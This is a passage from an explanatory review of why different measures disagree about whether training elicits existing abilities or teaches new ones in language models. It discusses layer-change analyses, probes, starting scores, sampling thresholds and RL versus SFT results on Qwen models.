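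Measures of how much each layer changed often conflict with tests of which layers affect the model's answers. Li and colleagues found that the layers that changed most were often not the ones their models relied on for the task. When Yan and colleagues copied activations from a trained Qwen model into the original, layers 18 to 20 seemed to trigger the memorized answers, but the largest changes were in layers 21 and 22. Even two measures of similarity can disagree about the same layer, as the comparison of raw activations with sparse features showed.

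Du and colleagues' tests agreed more closely. Adding the strengthened layout features to the original model mainly improved its format, which pointed to elicitation. Their repeated-sampling test also pointed to elicitation, but it used a different Qwen model, so the two results don't come from the same training run.

### Where the disagreements come from

Some tests disagree because they measure different things. A probe measures whether the activations carry information, label count measures how easily training gives the model access to it, and pass@1 measures how reliably the model uses it. A chemistry model could encode the right answer, need 500 labels to start using it, and still answer incorrectly half the time. The probe would suggest elicitation and the label count would suggest teaching, even though both measurements were correct.

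Other disagreements come from the starting score. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training, while Morris and colleagues report 63.6%. Training with random rewards brought the score to about 71%, a gain of 21 points from the lower starting score that would be only 7 from the higher one, though the two evaluations may not be directly comparable. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template lowered the base model's score considerably, so training could raise the score just by adapting the model to the template. According to *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a prompt of irrelevant text raised the score by 19.4 points without training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that to support a claim of better reasoning, a trained model should at least beat what worked examples in the prompt can achieve without training.

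The choice of threshold has a similar effect, because an answer that is missing from 16 attempts may appear in 1,000.

The training algorithm also matters. With thirteen trained parameters, reinforcement learning brought out more of Qwen's ability than SFT did, but SFT was better for storing random codes. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) links the success of reinforcement learning to how much probability the base model already gives the desired behavior. A failed reinforcement learning run may therefore show only that the model rarely tried the right approach.

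Finally, one run can contain both elicitation and teaching. In Du and colleagues' model, about 86% of the strengthening of features happened in the first 50 of 600 steps, while reasoning improved more slowly. In Shao and colleagues' experiment with correct rewards, Qwen first wrote more code, then less as it got better at reasoning in words. Shao and colleagues suggest that it was learning something real by then. A test that measures only the early jump would mostly detect the old habit, while a test on the problems solved last might detect a new skill.
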